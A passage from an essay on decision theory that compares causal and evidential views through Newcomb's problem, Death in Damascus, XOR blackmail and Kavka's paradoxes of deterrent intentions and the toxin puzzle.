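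Eve's result is avoidable, however. Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent ranks complete plans by her initial probabilities and utilities, then performs the act that the best plan assigns to her present situation. In effect, she does what she would have bound herself to do. This rule lets Eve stop without special willpower or an earlier promise. Meacham admits that it gives odd advice in other cases. For an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she will drink if she goes, the best plan is to go and stay sober, so under the rule she should go.

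It is unclear how much the infinite apple case shows, but Meacham also discusses a finite case, due to Reed Richter, with a forecaster. A highly reliable forecast has predicted whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death will meet him in the predicted city. The man is tired and thirsty, halfway between the cities and an hour from each. Nightfall is five hours away, and jackals will then come for anyone still in the desert. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that he will end up there, and hence that Death is waiting there, so under CDT he turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus, and he wanders back and forth for four hours, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and go straight there.

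The walker's case is more embarrassing for CDT than the defender's. The defender does badly because the attacker responds to what she is like, and a causal theorist can fairly say that the attacker penalizes her for being reasonable. The walker wastes four hours only because he keeps changing his mind, and he can see in advance that this will happen.

Even if Meacham is wrong and the inability to bind oneself is a good excuse, that excuse does not cover every case. He imagines a forecaster who made the prediction before the agent was born. The agent could never have influenced it, so if she follows CDT, she takes both boxes however good she is at binding herself, and probably gets $1,000. She has also made no mistake in preparing. Here the causal theorist has to argue that ending up poorer than other people is no sign of having chosen badly.

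### Causal theorists who take one box

Wolfgang Spohn worked out his own version of CDT in 1976 and was a convinced two-boxer for decades. He accepted the standard explanation of why two-boxers end up poorer, that the forecaster rewards irrationality, until it began to sound self-pitying to him. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) argues that a causal theorist should take one box after all.

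His argument concerns what connects the forecast with the act. If two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they presumably have a common cause. Ellery Eells had suggested in 1982 that some unknown feature of the agent influences the forecast, and also influences her act through her beliefs and desires. But she knows her beliefs and desires when she chooses. Given that knowledge, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, so she should take both boxes.

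Spohn proposes that the common cause is the decision itself, which he treats as a separate event from the act of reaching for a box. If you decide early enough, your decision influences the forecast and later causes you to reach for a box. A causal theorist should then judge the decision by all its effects, including its effect on the forecast. With a forecaster of accuracy 0.9, deciding on one box is worth $900,000 and deciding on two is worth $101,000, the same values as with binding.

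Spohn illustrates the idea by changing the smoking story. If a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, you may as well smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, you should avoid having the desire if you can, and without it you will not smoke. Spohn counts this as causal reasoning because he still gives no weight to mere signs. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast matters to the decision only because the decision helps to cause it.

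The argument works best for the toxin puzzle, where you must be decided by midnight on drinking the toxin at noon the next day. On Spohn's reading, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink. Newcomb's problem is harder for the argument, because you may not hear about the boxes until you are standing in front of them. Spohn replies that you may have been committed all along without knowing it, just as most people have never wondered whether polar bears live in the African wild but find, when asked, that their minds were already made up. He concedes that being committed to one box in this way sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account.

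Neal disputes that part. People can reconsider and reverse a view they have long held, and he includes the freedom to do so among the conditions of the problem. He means freedom in the everyday sense, which is compatible with determinism. If you reconsider after the boxes are filled, you make the decision that moves your hand too late to affect what is in them. A forecaster might still have predicted where your rethinking would lead, but he would have done so by reading the character that produced the decision. That brings back something like Eells's account and his conclusion that you should take both boxes.

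This objection seems right for most forecasters that anyone could build. One who sorts people by age and profession has never observed your commitment, and will make the same prediction about you as about the person next to you with the opposite one. Your decision does not cause such a forecast, so by Spohn's own standard you should take both boxes. His argument has more force against someone who has watched you closely for years, and more still if you are a person who does not reopen questions. (*Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, a reply to Spohn, also arrives at one box, using causal diagrams supplemented with knowledge that is not causal.)

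A different revision of CDT evaluates plans instead of single acts. In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer (2022) defends a constraint on rational preference that he calls the Guaranteed Principle, and presents a problem involving successive choices in which standard versions of CDT violate it. In *A plan-based causal decision theory*, Rothfus (2022) argues that the violation arises because causal theorists usually value present and future acts differently. He proposes a version that values them in the same way and satisfies the principle in Spencer's problem.

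A mismatch of this kind arises on the night before the boxes are opened, when the forecast has already been made. If a follower of CDT learned that night that she would take one box the next day, she would be pleased, because it would suggest that the million is there. When she chooses the next day, she will give that consideration no weight. Treating the two days' acts as parts of one plan would remove the mismatch, but it would not by itself lead her to take one box, because a plan adopted after the forecast has no more effect on the contents of the box than a single act has.

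### When the forecaster simulates you

Neal holds that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem, but that this answer is not always to take both boxes. He would take both in scenarios someone could stage today, where the forecaster relies on statistical patterns. He offers these scenarios partly to answer José Luis Bermúdez, who had challenged defenders of the puzzle to describe a scenario fully and explain how a rational person could come to trust the forecast.

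Neal argues that a forecaster could be nearly perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. On a functionalist view of consciousness, which holds that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would also be conscious, and its experience would be indistinguishable from a real participant's. So when you stand before the boxes, you cannot tell whether you are the participant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, the forecaster has not yet filled the opaque box, and your choice will cause the forecaster to fill it or leave it empty.

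Let s be your probability of being the simulation, and suppose that even as the simulation you would care how much money the real participant gets. Choosing one box gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and loses $1,000 if you are not, so it is the better choice whenever s exceeds 1/1001. The calculation is much the same for an agent who does not know whether the forecaster has examined her yet. Reconsidering makes no difference, because an accurate simulation will reconsider in the same way.

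Neal acknowledges that some people will think such a scenario breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. He also considers the case where simulations are somewhat unreliable and the forecaster runs several to improve the prediction. A participant may then do best to choose at random between one box and two.

The same reasoning can give a follower of CDT a reason to retaliate. An attacker might decide whether to attack by simulating the defender's response. A defender who sees an attack then does not know whether she is real or simulated. If she is simulated, retaliating will deter the attacker and save the real defender 50. If she is real, it will leave her 10 worse off than yielding. She should retaliate if her probability of being the simulation is above 1/6. But CDT still favours yielding to opponents who judge her by her record and reputation instead of simulating her.

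## The evidential view and where it stops favouring commitment

Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) agree with followers of causal decision theory (CDT) that their choice cannot change what is in the boxes, but they don't think this matters. When the forecaster is good, people who take one box usually get the million, and on the evidential view that is reason enough to do so.

### Choosing what you would be glad to learn

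Richard Jeffrey gave EDT its standard form in *The Logic of Decision*. He treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions, so an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts just as she can to tomorrow's weather. She can then choose the act she would be most pleased to learn that she will perform.

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a book of essays, Gallow describes a version of the problem in which you already have the prize. An evil genius has given you a sealed envelope containing a cheque, and you want to leave her with as little money as possible. You can now give her £1,000 or keep it. Years ago she scanned your brain and predicted your choice. She wrote the cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay, and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She is right about 60% of the time. Under EDT, paying is therefore worth £599,400 and keeping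 the money £400,600, so a follower of EDT pays, even though the amount on the cheque is already fixed and the cheque is already theirs. Gallow adds two real-life examples. Voting is evidence that other people like you are voting too, and so that your candidate will win, though your own vote will almost certainly not change the result. A Calvinist who resists temptation gets evidence that God has predestined her for heaven, though God decided this long ago.

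Ahmed's book *Evidence, decision and causality* (2014) defends the evidential view. Most philosophers think that an agent needs causal knowledge to choose well. Ahmed argues that she should instead be guided by what her act is a symptom of, and he looks for exceptions to this view in economics, quantum mechanics and philosophers' thought experiments.

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, concedes that familiar decisions cannot settle the dispute, because both theories give the same advice in normal circumstances. He rejects CDT for more general reasons, one being that it is the more complicated theory. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, notes that EDT gives the same answer however one divides up the possible states of the world, whereas many causal theories work only if the states are independent of the acts.

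Horwich also objects that CDT allows situations in which every available act is irrational. The man hunted by Death faces such a situation if he must settle on a city. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo subtracts 1. If Death predicts correctly 99% of the time, EDT values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9. A follower of EDT therefore stays, while a follower of CDT keeps changing her mind.

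Horwich's remaining complaints are that CDT has an arbitrary bias about time and that it separates what an agent ought to do from what she ought to hope for. For example, a follower of CDT may hope overnight that she will take one box, then take both in the morning. Causal theorists accept this separation because they think hoping for good news and producing good results are different activities. The second complaint will therefore persuade few people who weren't already inclined to agree with Horwich.

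### Two prisoners who think alike

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side", one for each prisoner.

Lewis shows this by giving the prisoners Newcomb's prizes. Each can take a thousand dollars, which counts as ratting on the other, and each receives a million if the other does not take the thousand. As in Newcomb's problem, my choice has no causal effect on whether I get my million. Here, though, the million depends on your choice rather than on a prediction of mine. But if you think much as I do, your choice is good evidence of what I will choose. Carlsmith's two identical programs are the extreme case of this similarity. Lewis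 does not require anyone to make the prediction. My choice only has to be predictable from some process, and your deliberation is such a process.

Let r be my probability that you will choose as I do. EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem, with r replacing the forecaster's accuracy, so the threshold is again 0.5005. A follower of EDT stays loyal to anyone whose choices match hers slightly more often than chance.

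Lewis thought ratting was rational. Leslie (1991) complains that Lewis did not accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which an exact double does whatever you do. If you want a bird killed in the other half, you need only throw a stone at one in yours. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He grants that it is not real causation, but thinks it just as good for making sure things get done.

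José Luis Bermúdez objected that Lewis's argument removes what makes the dilemma puzzling. A prisoner is tempted to rat because she might get away with it while the other stays loyal, and she fears staying loyal because the other might rat. If she is sure that the other will do whatever she does, she can ignore both outcomes and has an easy choice between mutual loyalty and mutual betrayal. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis against Bermúdez. The objection seems to apply only to prisoners who are nearly exact copies. If r is 0.6, each prisoner still thinks there is a 40% chance that they will choose differently, so both the temptation and the fear remain, and EDT still favours loyalty.

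Lewis's argument is less useful to a defender who threatens to retaliate. She and the attacker have different options and different things to lose, so she can learn little about his choice by treating him as a copy of herself. The evidential link between her retaliating and his holding back has to come from his skill at predicting her.

### Knowing your own mind

EDT seems to give the wrong advice when smoking is harmless but a gene that causes cancer also makes people more likely to smoke. It appears to recommend not smoking, because abstaining is evidence of not having the gene. Eells answered that a person who knows her own beliefs and desires already has whatever evidence her choice would give her about the gene.

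Khan sets out the argument in steps. The gene can lead a rational person to smoke only by giving her certain beliefs and desires. Let T be a full description of her beliefs and desires. Given T, the gene makes no further difference to what she does:

P(smokes | T and gene) = P(smokes | T and no gene)

Probabilistic independence runs in both directions, so given T, her smoking is no further evidence of the gene:

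P(gene | T and smokes) = P(gene | T and doesn't smoke)

On the evidential view, someone who has noticed her craving may therefore smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after a story in which you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box. Eells thought that an agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle, would likewise stop her choice from giving her further evidence in every such case.

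The defence clears EDT of bad advice about smoking, but it also undermines the argument for taking one box. Let a be your probability that the million is there if you take one box, and b your probability that it is there if you take both. Then

V(two boxes) − V(one box) = 1,000 − 1,000,000(a − b)

With a forecaster of accuracy 0.9, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, so taking one box is far better. But if you learn enough about yourself to bring a and b within 0.001 of each other, taking both becomes better. Jeffrey similarly held that an agent acts on the probabilities and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and that by then she learns nothing more from her act.

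Neither Jeffrey nor Eells explained in enough detail how deliberation would get her there. Brian Skyrms tried to model the process and found that it can stall. In his model, an agent assigns a probability to taking both boxes, which rises while taking both has the higher expected value and falls while taking one does. The link between act and state weakens as she becomes surer of what she will do. Suppose she starts out undecided, when the link is strong. Taking one box looks better, so she drifts towards it until the gap between a and b has shrunk to 0.001. The two acts then have equal value, and she stops. If she went any further, taking both would look better and she would drift back. She ends up nearly sure of taking one box but unable to make up her mind completely.

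Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, changes one assumption of Skyrms's model. In that model, the link between act and state disappears only as the agent becomes certain of her act. In Huttegger's, she keeps learning about her own attitudes throughout, and a and b keep moving towards each other however undecided she is. Once they meet, they stay equal. She may drift towards one box at first, but she keeps deliberating at the point where Skyrms's agent stops. When the gap between a and b falls below 0.001, taking both boxes becomes more attractive and she starts to move towards that option. Huttegger finds that she ends up certain of taking both boxes, wherever she began. He asks why a rational person would stop reflecting merely because two options look equally good for the moment, when her act and the state are still correlated and she has more to learn.

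This seems the better picture of deliberation, but it depends on how much she can find out. Huttegger accepts that she may reasonably believe the forecaster knows more about how she makes decisions than she can learn by reflection. The gap may then stay wide, and she may take one box. In his terms, she does not see herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks something besides her beliefs, desires and rule of choice influences what she does. Lewis made a related objection to Eells. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but he thought a theory of choice should also guide people who know themselves less well. Huttegger replies that a similar objection applies to CDT, since few people can weigh every relevant causal relationship, and that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories.

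The source of the forecast therefore matters to a follower of EDT. If the forecaster used facts that she also knows about herself, such as what she studies, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction, and she takes both boxes. According to Gallow, Bermúdez thinks all realistic cases are like this, because people can gather whatever information is readily available about the prediction before they choose. If the forecaster used a brain scan that she could not interpret, her choice may still be evidence about the prediction. CDT gives the same advice in both cases.

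The defence would have the same effect on the defender who must set a secret machine before she knows whether an attack is coming. EDT favoured setting it to retaliate because doing so would be evidence that the attacker would not attack. If she already knows everything about herself that he used in his forecast, her choice gives her no further evidence about his decision, so she sets the machine to yield, as a follower of CDT would.

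(The two theories do not come together everywhere. Khan applies Huttegger's model to the choice between Damascus and Aleppo and finds that the outcome there depends on exactly how self-knowledge weakens the link. A causal theorist who allows for deliberation would flee with a probability of about 0.474, and the evidential agent does not reliably arrive at that answer.)

### Paying not to look

Evidentialists who reject the tickle defence, or who think that the forecaster knows more than they do, still take one box. But they no longer have a reason to do so once they know how the forecaster responded. This is why a follower of EDT doesn't pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem or retaliate after an attack.

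A follower of EDT can see this coming and will spend money to prevent it. Suppose both boxes are transparent, the forecaster's accuracy is 0.99, and somebody offers her a blindfold before she sees them. The forecaster can foresee whether she will wear it. With the blindfold on, she is in the ordinary Newcomb problem and takes one box, which is worth

0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000

Without it she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and the forecaster has probably predicted that. This is worth

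0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

She should therefore pay up to $979,000 not to look.

A follower of CDT would pay nothing for the blindfold, because she takes both boxes with or without it. Before the forecast, though, she would pay $979,000 to bind herself to taking one box. The blindfold helps a follower of EDT as binding helps a follower of CDT, except that the follower of EDT would still buy the blindfold after the forecaster had filled the boxes. Similarly, a defender who follows EDT and faces a forecast that is 90% accurate would pay up to 39 to keep reports of an attack from reaching her until the machine was locked. A follower of CDT would pay the same sum for a machine that retaliates.

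Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT. Economists commonly assume that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. Lewis had accused EDT of commending "the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about the theory but wrong to base the charge on Newcomb's problem, since other theories also recommend taking one box there without recommending that anyone avoid information. They support the charge with a new case.

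Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, dispute the assumption about information, arguing that it can be rational to turn down reliable information even when it is free. They instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way of doing that. Looking into the transparent boxes is not, because a follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whether she sees a million or an empty box.

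This is a reasonable defence of the blindfold, but she still needs one. If nobody offers it, she sees the boxes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. She could have left the thousand and got the million if the forecaster had expected her to, but EDT gives her no reason to leave the thousand.

### The termite letter

In the cases so far, a follower of EDT loses the evidential link and so abandons a plan that would have served her well. She can also do worse because a link remains. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents new counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. The one against EDT is called XOR blackmail, where "XOR" means "one or the other but not both". *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version, in which the victim is a share-trading program that has heard a rumour of a scandal about a chief executive.

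In the domestic version, a woman hears a rumour that termites have infested her house. The rumour has a 1% chance of being true, and if it is, the damage will cost her $1,000,000. A forecaster who never lies and is never wrong finds out whether there are termites and predicts whether she would pay if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. In the letter, he explains that he has sent it only because exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not pay.

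| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

Paying does nothing about termites. The expected losses of the two plans are

would pay: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $10,990

would refuse: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,000

Before any letter arrives, a follower of EDT agrees that refusing is better by $990. Once the letter comes, she pays, because the probability of termites given the letter is 0 if she pays and 1 if she refuses, so she expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. By the same reasoning she would have paid $900,000, and a person known to pay that much has an expected loss of $901,000. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

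Knowing her own desires will not stop her from paying here. In the smoking case, the link between act and gene ran through her desires, so knowing them could break it. The link between paying and a sound house comes from the letter. If she is sure that the letter is true and gives some chance to both paying and refusing, she can infer from either act whether the house has termites, however well she knows her own mind. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she pays even if she already knows that she will. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a summary from the research institute where Soares worked, makes the same contrast between the letter and the smoking case.

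An evidentialist can reply that $10,990 and $10,000 are the wrong figures to compare once the letter has arrived, because they are averages over everyone who hears such a rumour, including people who never receive a letter. Among people who do receive one, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000, and she has no reason to think herself an exception. She takes one box on the same grounds, because among people in her position one-boxers end up richer. If she had been warned, she would have spent up to $990 to have such letters destroyed unread, just as she would have bought the blindfold. Without a warning, she pays because that is the best she can do with what she knows.

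The reply is consistent, and it follows from the rule that an agent should use all her evidence. But payers who receive the letter look fortunate only because the forecaster sends payers no letter when their houses are infested. Overall, payers lose houses to termites as often as refusers do, and they also lose the thousands they pay. An evidentialist who defends paying therefore cannot argue for one-boxing simply from how one-boxers fare on average. She must compare only people who know what she knows when she acts. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, thinks the argument from average returns was never strong, since for almost any two theories there are cases where each does better. He describes a case involving successive choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT.

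## Kavka and Lewis on intending a retaliation one should not carry out

A defender who would yield under attack can protect herself by buying a machine that retaliates for her. Without such a machine, she might try to get the same protection by sincerely intending to retaliate, provided the attacker can tell what she intends. A deterrent intention is an intention to retaliate if attacked, formed to prevent the attack. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, argued that it can be right to form one even if you know that retaliating would be wrong. He also argued that a person who is both rational and good cannot form such an intention.

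### When a bluff would fail

Kavka's example is a nuclear power whose leaders believe that only the threat of retaliation will prevent a nuclear attack. They expect spies or leaks to expose a bluff. They also know that retaliating after a surprise attack would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

He calls a case of this kind a Special Deterrent Situation. The agent reasonably and correctly believes four things:

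1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it occurs.
2. This intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The offence and the threatened harm are both very large, and the threatened harm is about as large as the offence or smaller.
4. If the offence occurred anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

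An attacker responds to what he believes about the defender, so a convincing bluff would protect her as well as a real intention would. She needs the real intention only if he would see through a bluff, perhaps because she lies badly, because she is a group that has to decide collectively, or because he is shrewd and knows her well. Kavka concedes that bluffing is usually promising and that few actual situations meet all his conditions. He studies such situations anyway because writers on nuclear strategy often claimed that deterrence works only if the defending nation really means to retaliate. His other reason is that if a moral principle fails in a possible situation, its truth depends on that situation never arising.

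Kavka also needs the moral premise that when the stakes are enormous, one ought to do whatever has the highest expected utility. To make this acceptable to people who are not utilitarians, he limits it to cases where the stakes are harms, where people will probably suffer serious injustice if the agent does not maximize expected utility, and where maximizing it carries at most a small risk of her doing something inherently evil. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill innocent people deliberately can accept this premise, unless she also thinks it is always wrong to intend or risk such killing.

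Suppose that an attack would kill ten million people and has a 50% chance of happening if the defender makes no threat. A sincere threat lowers the chance to 1%, but if the attack comes anyway, her retaliation kills another ten million. The expected deaths are

no threat: 0.5 × 10 million = 5 million

sincere threat: 0.01 × 20 million = 200,000

On these figures she should form the intention, but the condition on the size of the threatened harm matters. If retaliation would kill 500 million people, the expected deaths with the threat would be 0.01 × 510 million = 5.1 million, and she would do better not to make the threat.

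### Three paradoxes

The conclusion that she should form the intention conflicts with what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. We think a would-be murderer whose victim dies of a heart attack before he can act is as bad as a successful one. Making the intention conditional seems to matter little. If I intend to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, and he happens not to insult me again, I am about as bad as if he had and I had killed him.

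Kavka replies that, under the principle, the assessment of an intention depends only on the act intended. This is usually reasonable, because an intention usually has no important effects except through the act. But a deterrent intention also affects what somebody else does. The defender wants to have the intention only because it keeps the attacker away, which gives her no reason to retaliate once he has come. She can therefore want to have it without any desire to retaliate. Kavka calls such intentions "self-stultifying" because, if they work, the person who has them never acts on them.

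Kavka's next paradox is that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, even though it would be right to form it. Suppose she recognises conclusive moral reasons against retaliating. If she is good, those reasons settle the matter for her, and if she is also rational, she will then not be disposed to retaliate. She can vow to retaliate, but Kavka counts this only as trying to form the intention. A few unusual people might give themselves the disposition by vowing. He argues that even they would not have a rational intention, because that depends on how the agent sees the reasons for the act.

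He explains the difficulty by noting that an intention both completes the act of forming it and begins the act intended, and here the reasons for the two acts conflict. A vengeful person doesn't face this conflict, so she can do the right thing by forming the intention to retaliate, while a good person cannot.

Kavka's third paradox is that it can be right for a good person to corrupt herself, because she has to make herself worse to become able to threaten retaliation. Strategists had already considered leaving retaliation to people known to be vengeful, or to automatic machines. Kavka adds that the defender could leave it to her own future self. Since vowing will not work, she has to start some process that she hopes will change her values, such as re-education. He compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. A vengeful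 temper could be as useful to the defender as a machine that retaliates for her, apart from any harm it does her elsewhere.

The obvious objection is that good people are bad at corrupting themselves and would do better to bluff. Kavka answers that the defender can do both, bluffing while she tries to change and continuing to bluff if she fails. He adds that some agents, perhaps including the nuclear powers, may already have the vengeful intention, and by the same argument it would be wrong for them to reform. In a footnote, he notes a more serious limit, which is that a person who has made herself vengeful may do other evil things too. The argument therefore covers only cases in which the combined risk stays small, which makes the pure cases even rarer.

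Kavka was willing to give up the Wrongful Intentions Principle in the case of deterrent intentions. He found it much harder to accept that virtue can prevent right action or that morality can require self-corruption, and he saw no entirely satisfactory solution.

### The toxin puzzle

Lewis (1984) points out in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* that deterrence raises two different paradoxes. The moral paradox is that it may be good to form an intention that it would be evil to fulfil. The paradox of instrumental rationality is that forming an intention may serve one's ends, whatever those ends are worth, even though fulfilling it would not. The two coincide when the ends are good and so urgent that it would be wrong to pursue them badly.

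Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 presents the second paradox without the first. A billionaire puts a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to be paid. The money would arrive hours before the time to drink it, and you are free to change your mind.

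Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces Kavka's perfect test of your intention with a fallible one. Let M be the value of the money, T the cost of the illness, and p the probability that the test reads you correctly when you answer truthfully. Then

intend to drink: p × M − T

don't intend to drink: (1 − p) × M

If M is 1,000,000, T is 100,000 and p is 0.9, intending is worth 800,000 and not intending is worth 100,000. Intending is better whenever p exceeds 0.55, the same threshold as in a Newcomb problem with prizes in the same proportion.

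Wapner's calculation subtracts the illness from your payoff whenever you intend to drink, so it assumes that anyone who intends to drink will drink. Intending to drink and then leaving the vial alone would be worth 900,000. But by tomorrow afternoon the billionaire will have paid you or not, and drinking will only make you ill for a day. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink. Kavka concluded that you therefore cannot intend to drink, because "our intentions are constrained by our reasons for action", much as evidence constrains beliefs. You cannot believe something just because somebody offers to pay you to.

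The toxin puzzle removes most of what complicates a threat. Drinking the toxin hurts nobody else, so morality is not at issue, and there is no enemy to provoke a desire for revenge. The intention is also unconditional. A defender may hope that the attack never comes and avoid thinking about what she would do, but you know that tomorrow afternoon will come. The puzzle leaves the question of whether you can intend to do something when you have reasons to intend it but no reason to do it.

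Wapner compares drinking the toxin to the follow-through of a golf swing, an analogy he takes from Carl Hoefer and colleagues. The follow-through cannot affect the ball, which has already left the club, but a player who knew she could not follow through would be unable to swing properly. Wapner adds that lie detectors are probably already accurate enough for a real experiment with the toxin, though he knows of no such experiment.

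Kavka's conclusion is convincing when acting would do serious harm. He limited it to cases where you have substantial reasons not to act, and it is less convincing outside them. If the vial held something that only tasted bitter, many people could probably decide to drink it and then do so without reconsidering. Threats also vary in how bad it would be to carry them out, so his argument applies most strongly to the terrible ones that interested him and less strongly to a threat to send back a bad meal.

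### Two acts and one person

Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. David Gauthier had argued that if forming the intention to retaliate was rational, retaliating must be too, and that nobody can consistently accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Lewis replies that these opposite judgements are about different acts, forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow. He finds it sad that the right act might cause the wrong one. Causal theorists make the same separation in Newcomb's problem.

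Lewis raises a better objection on Gauthier's behalf. To implant an intention in yourself, you have to implant something that would move you to act, which means a desire; muttering "I shall" is not enough. Once you have a desire to retaliate, retaliating satisfies it and so seems instrumentally rational. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire does not fit with the rest of what you want. That seems right for a desire that stays isolated. But if the change reorganised everything the defender cared about, retaliating would serve her new desires as a whole, and Lewis would have to call it wrong by her former standards.

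It is harder to judge the person who forms the intention. Suppose missile crews have formed the intention to retaliate because their country needed them to. They did the right thing by forming it, but they are now ready to massacre people who have no say over their government. Lewis calls them both benefactors and fiends, and declines to give an overall verdict. A person has many moral aspects, and Lewis thinks only a last judgement would need to add them up.

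Lewis then denies that any of this describes actual nuclear deterrence. He compares the case to a bargain in which the Devil offers to save seven souls in exchange for yours. A Christian asked whether accepting would make you a hero or a damned soul should reply that the case is bogus, because the Devil has no power to buy or sell salvation. Lewis thinks it equally bogus to imagine a commander who knows, after a nuclear attack, that retaliation could achieve only vengeance. The commander would know that there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them had been, but not how much of his country would survive or what the enemy still had in reserve. A counterattack might kill vast numbers of people for nothing, but it might also destroy unfired missiles or stop the war, so launching it could be the right gamble.

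The crews can therefore intend to counterattack only if, and only so far as, it would be right. Lewis thinks this is enough of a threat, because even a strike aimed only at missiles would destroy much else, and the enemy could not be sure that an angry commander would stop there. If so, nobody needs the vengeful intention, and forming it would be wrong because it adds danger for no benefit. Kavka and the philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested to him that deterring an all-out attack still requires a threat of pure revenge in addition to the limited ones. Lewis answered that people under such an attack could not recognise it as all-out, and would still be launching their missiles in the hope of doing some good.

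His claim that deterrence is easy is a factual judgement, which he supports mainly by noting that a much smaller American arsenal had seemed enough to deter Stalin. His argument from ignorance is stronger, but it does not extend far beyond nuclear war. The defender in the simple game knows that retaliating will lower her payoff by 10 and achieve nothing. Someone who threatens to sue over a small debt may also know that the case would cost more than it recovers. Such people cannot tell themselves that carrying out the threat might do some good, though they can often bluff.

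### Anger and the rational defender

The early supporters of nuclear deterrence thought they were describing what a fully rational government would do. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, tries to defend them against Kavka. He grants that threatening can be rational while retaliating is not, and asks whether the person who makes the threat can also be fully rational.

One argument against this is that rational people are disposed to act rationally, whereas someone who intends to retaliate is disposed not to. Kroon answers that a disposition need not hold in every conceivable situation. A glass is fragile even if some freak condition would toughen it, and a person is no less rational now because Alzheimer's disease would one day make her irrational. She may even keep such a weakness on purpose. Kroon imagines Smith, who would become psychotic and dangerous if a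 certain event happened. She refuses a cure because this prospect deters others from causing the event. Her refusal seems sensible, but she does not intend to become psychotic, so her case does not involve a deterrent intention.

Kroon also finds in Kavka what he thinks is the most plausible argument that a rational defender cannot intend to retaliate. On this account, a defender forms a conditional intention by imagining that the attack has happened and choosing based on what she cares about now. If she is rational, she sees that retaliating would only add to the misery, so she cannot choose it.

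Kroon objects that this leaves out emotion. When the defender imagines the attack coming after everything she has done to show how much she cares about preventing it, she gets angry. In the imagined scene, she wants revenge more than she wants what is best, and she chooses to retaliate. She takes this as a fair guide to what she might really do, so she keeps her weapons and makes them easy to use. Her opponents know that people react this way. She has not corrupted herself, because she still prefers not to retaliate if the attack comes, and she won't if she is still rational then.

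People often feel braver watching a violent film than they would be in a real fight, so imagined anger may be a poor guide to how they would act. Kroon accepts that this weakens some threats, such as the American threat to retaliate for an attack on Western Europe, but he expects anger to be more reliable when the attack is on one's own country. If deterrence fails and the defender retaliates, Kroon says she was unlucky, because she turns out to be less than fully rational while a twin whose identical threat succeeded remains fully rational.

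On this account, even a weak threat can work. In the simple game, the attacker will hold back if he thinks the chance that the defender will lose her temper is above 1/11. But a defender who predicts that she might lose her temper has not thereby decided to retaliate. Kroon partly concedes this when he says that the vengeful state of mind he describes is enough for a serious threat even if it is not a rational intention. If it is not, he has shown how a rational person can deter an attack without the intention, which does not refute Kavka's claim about the intention. The difference between predicting and intending is clear in the toxin puzzle, where nobody would expect to drink the toxin out of anger.

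### A threat that never fails

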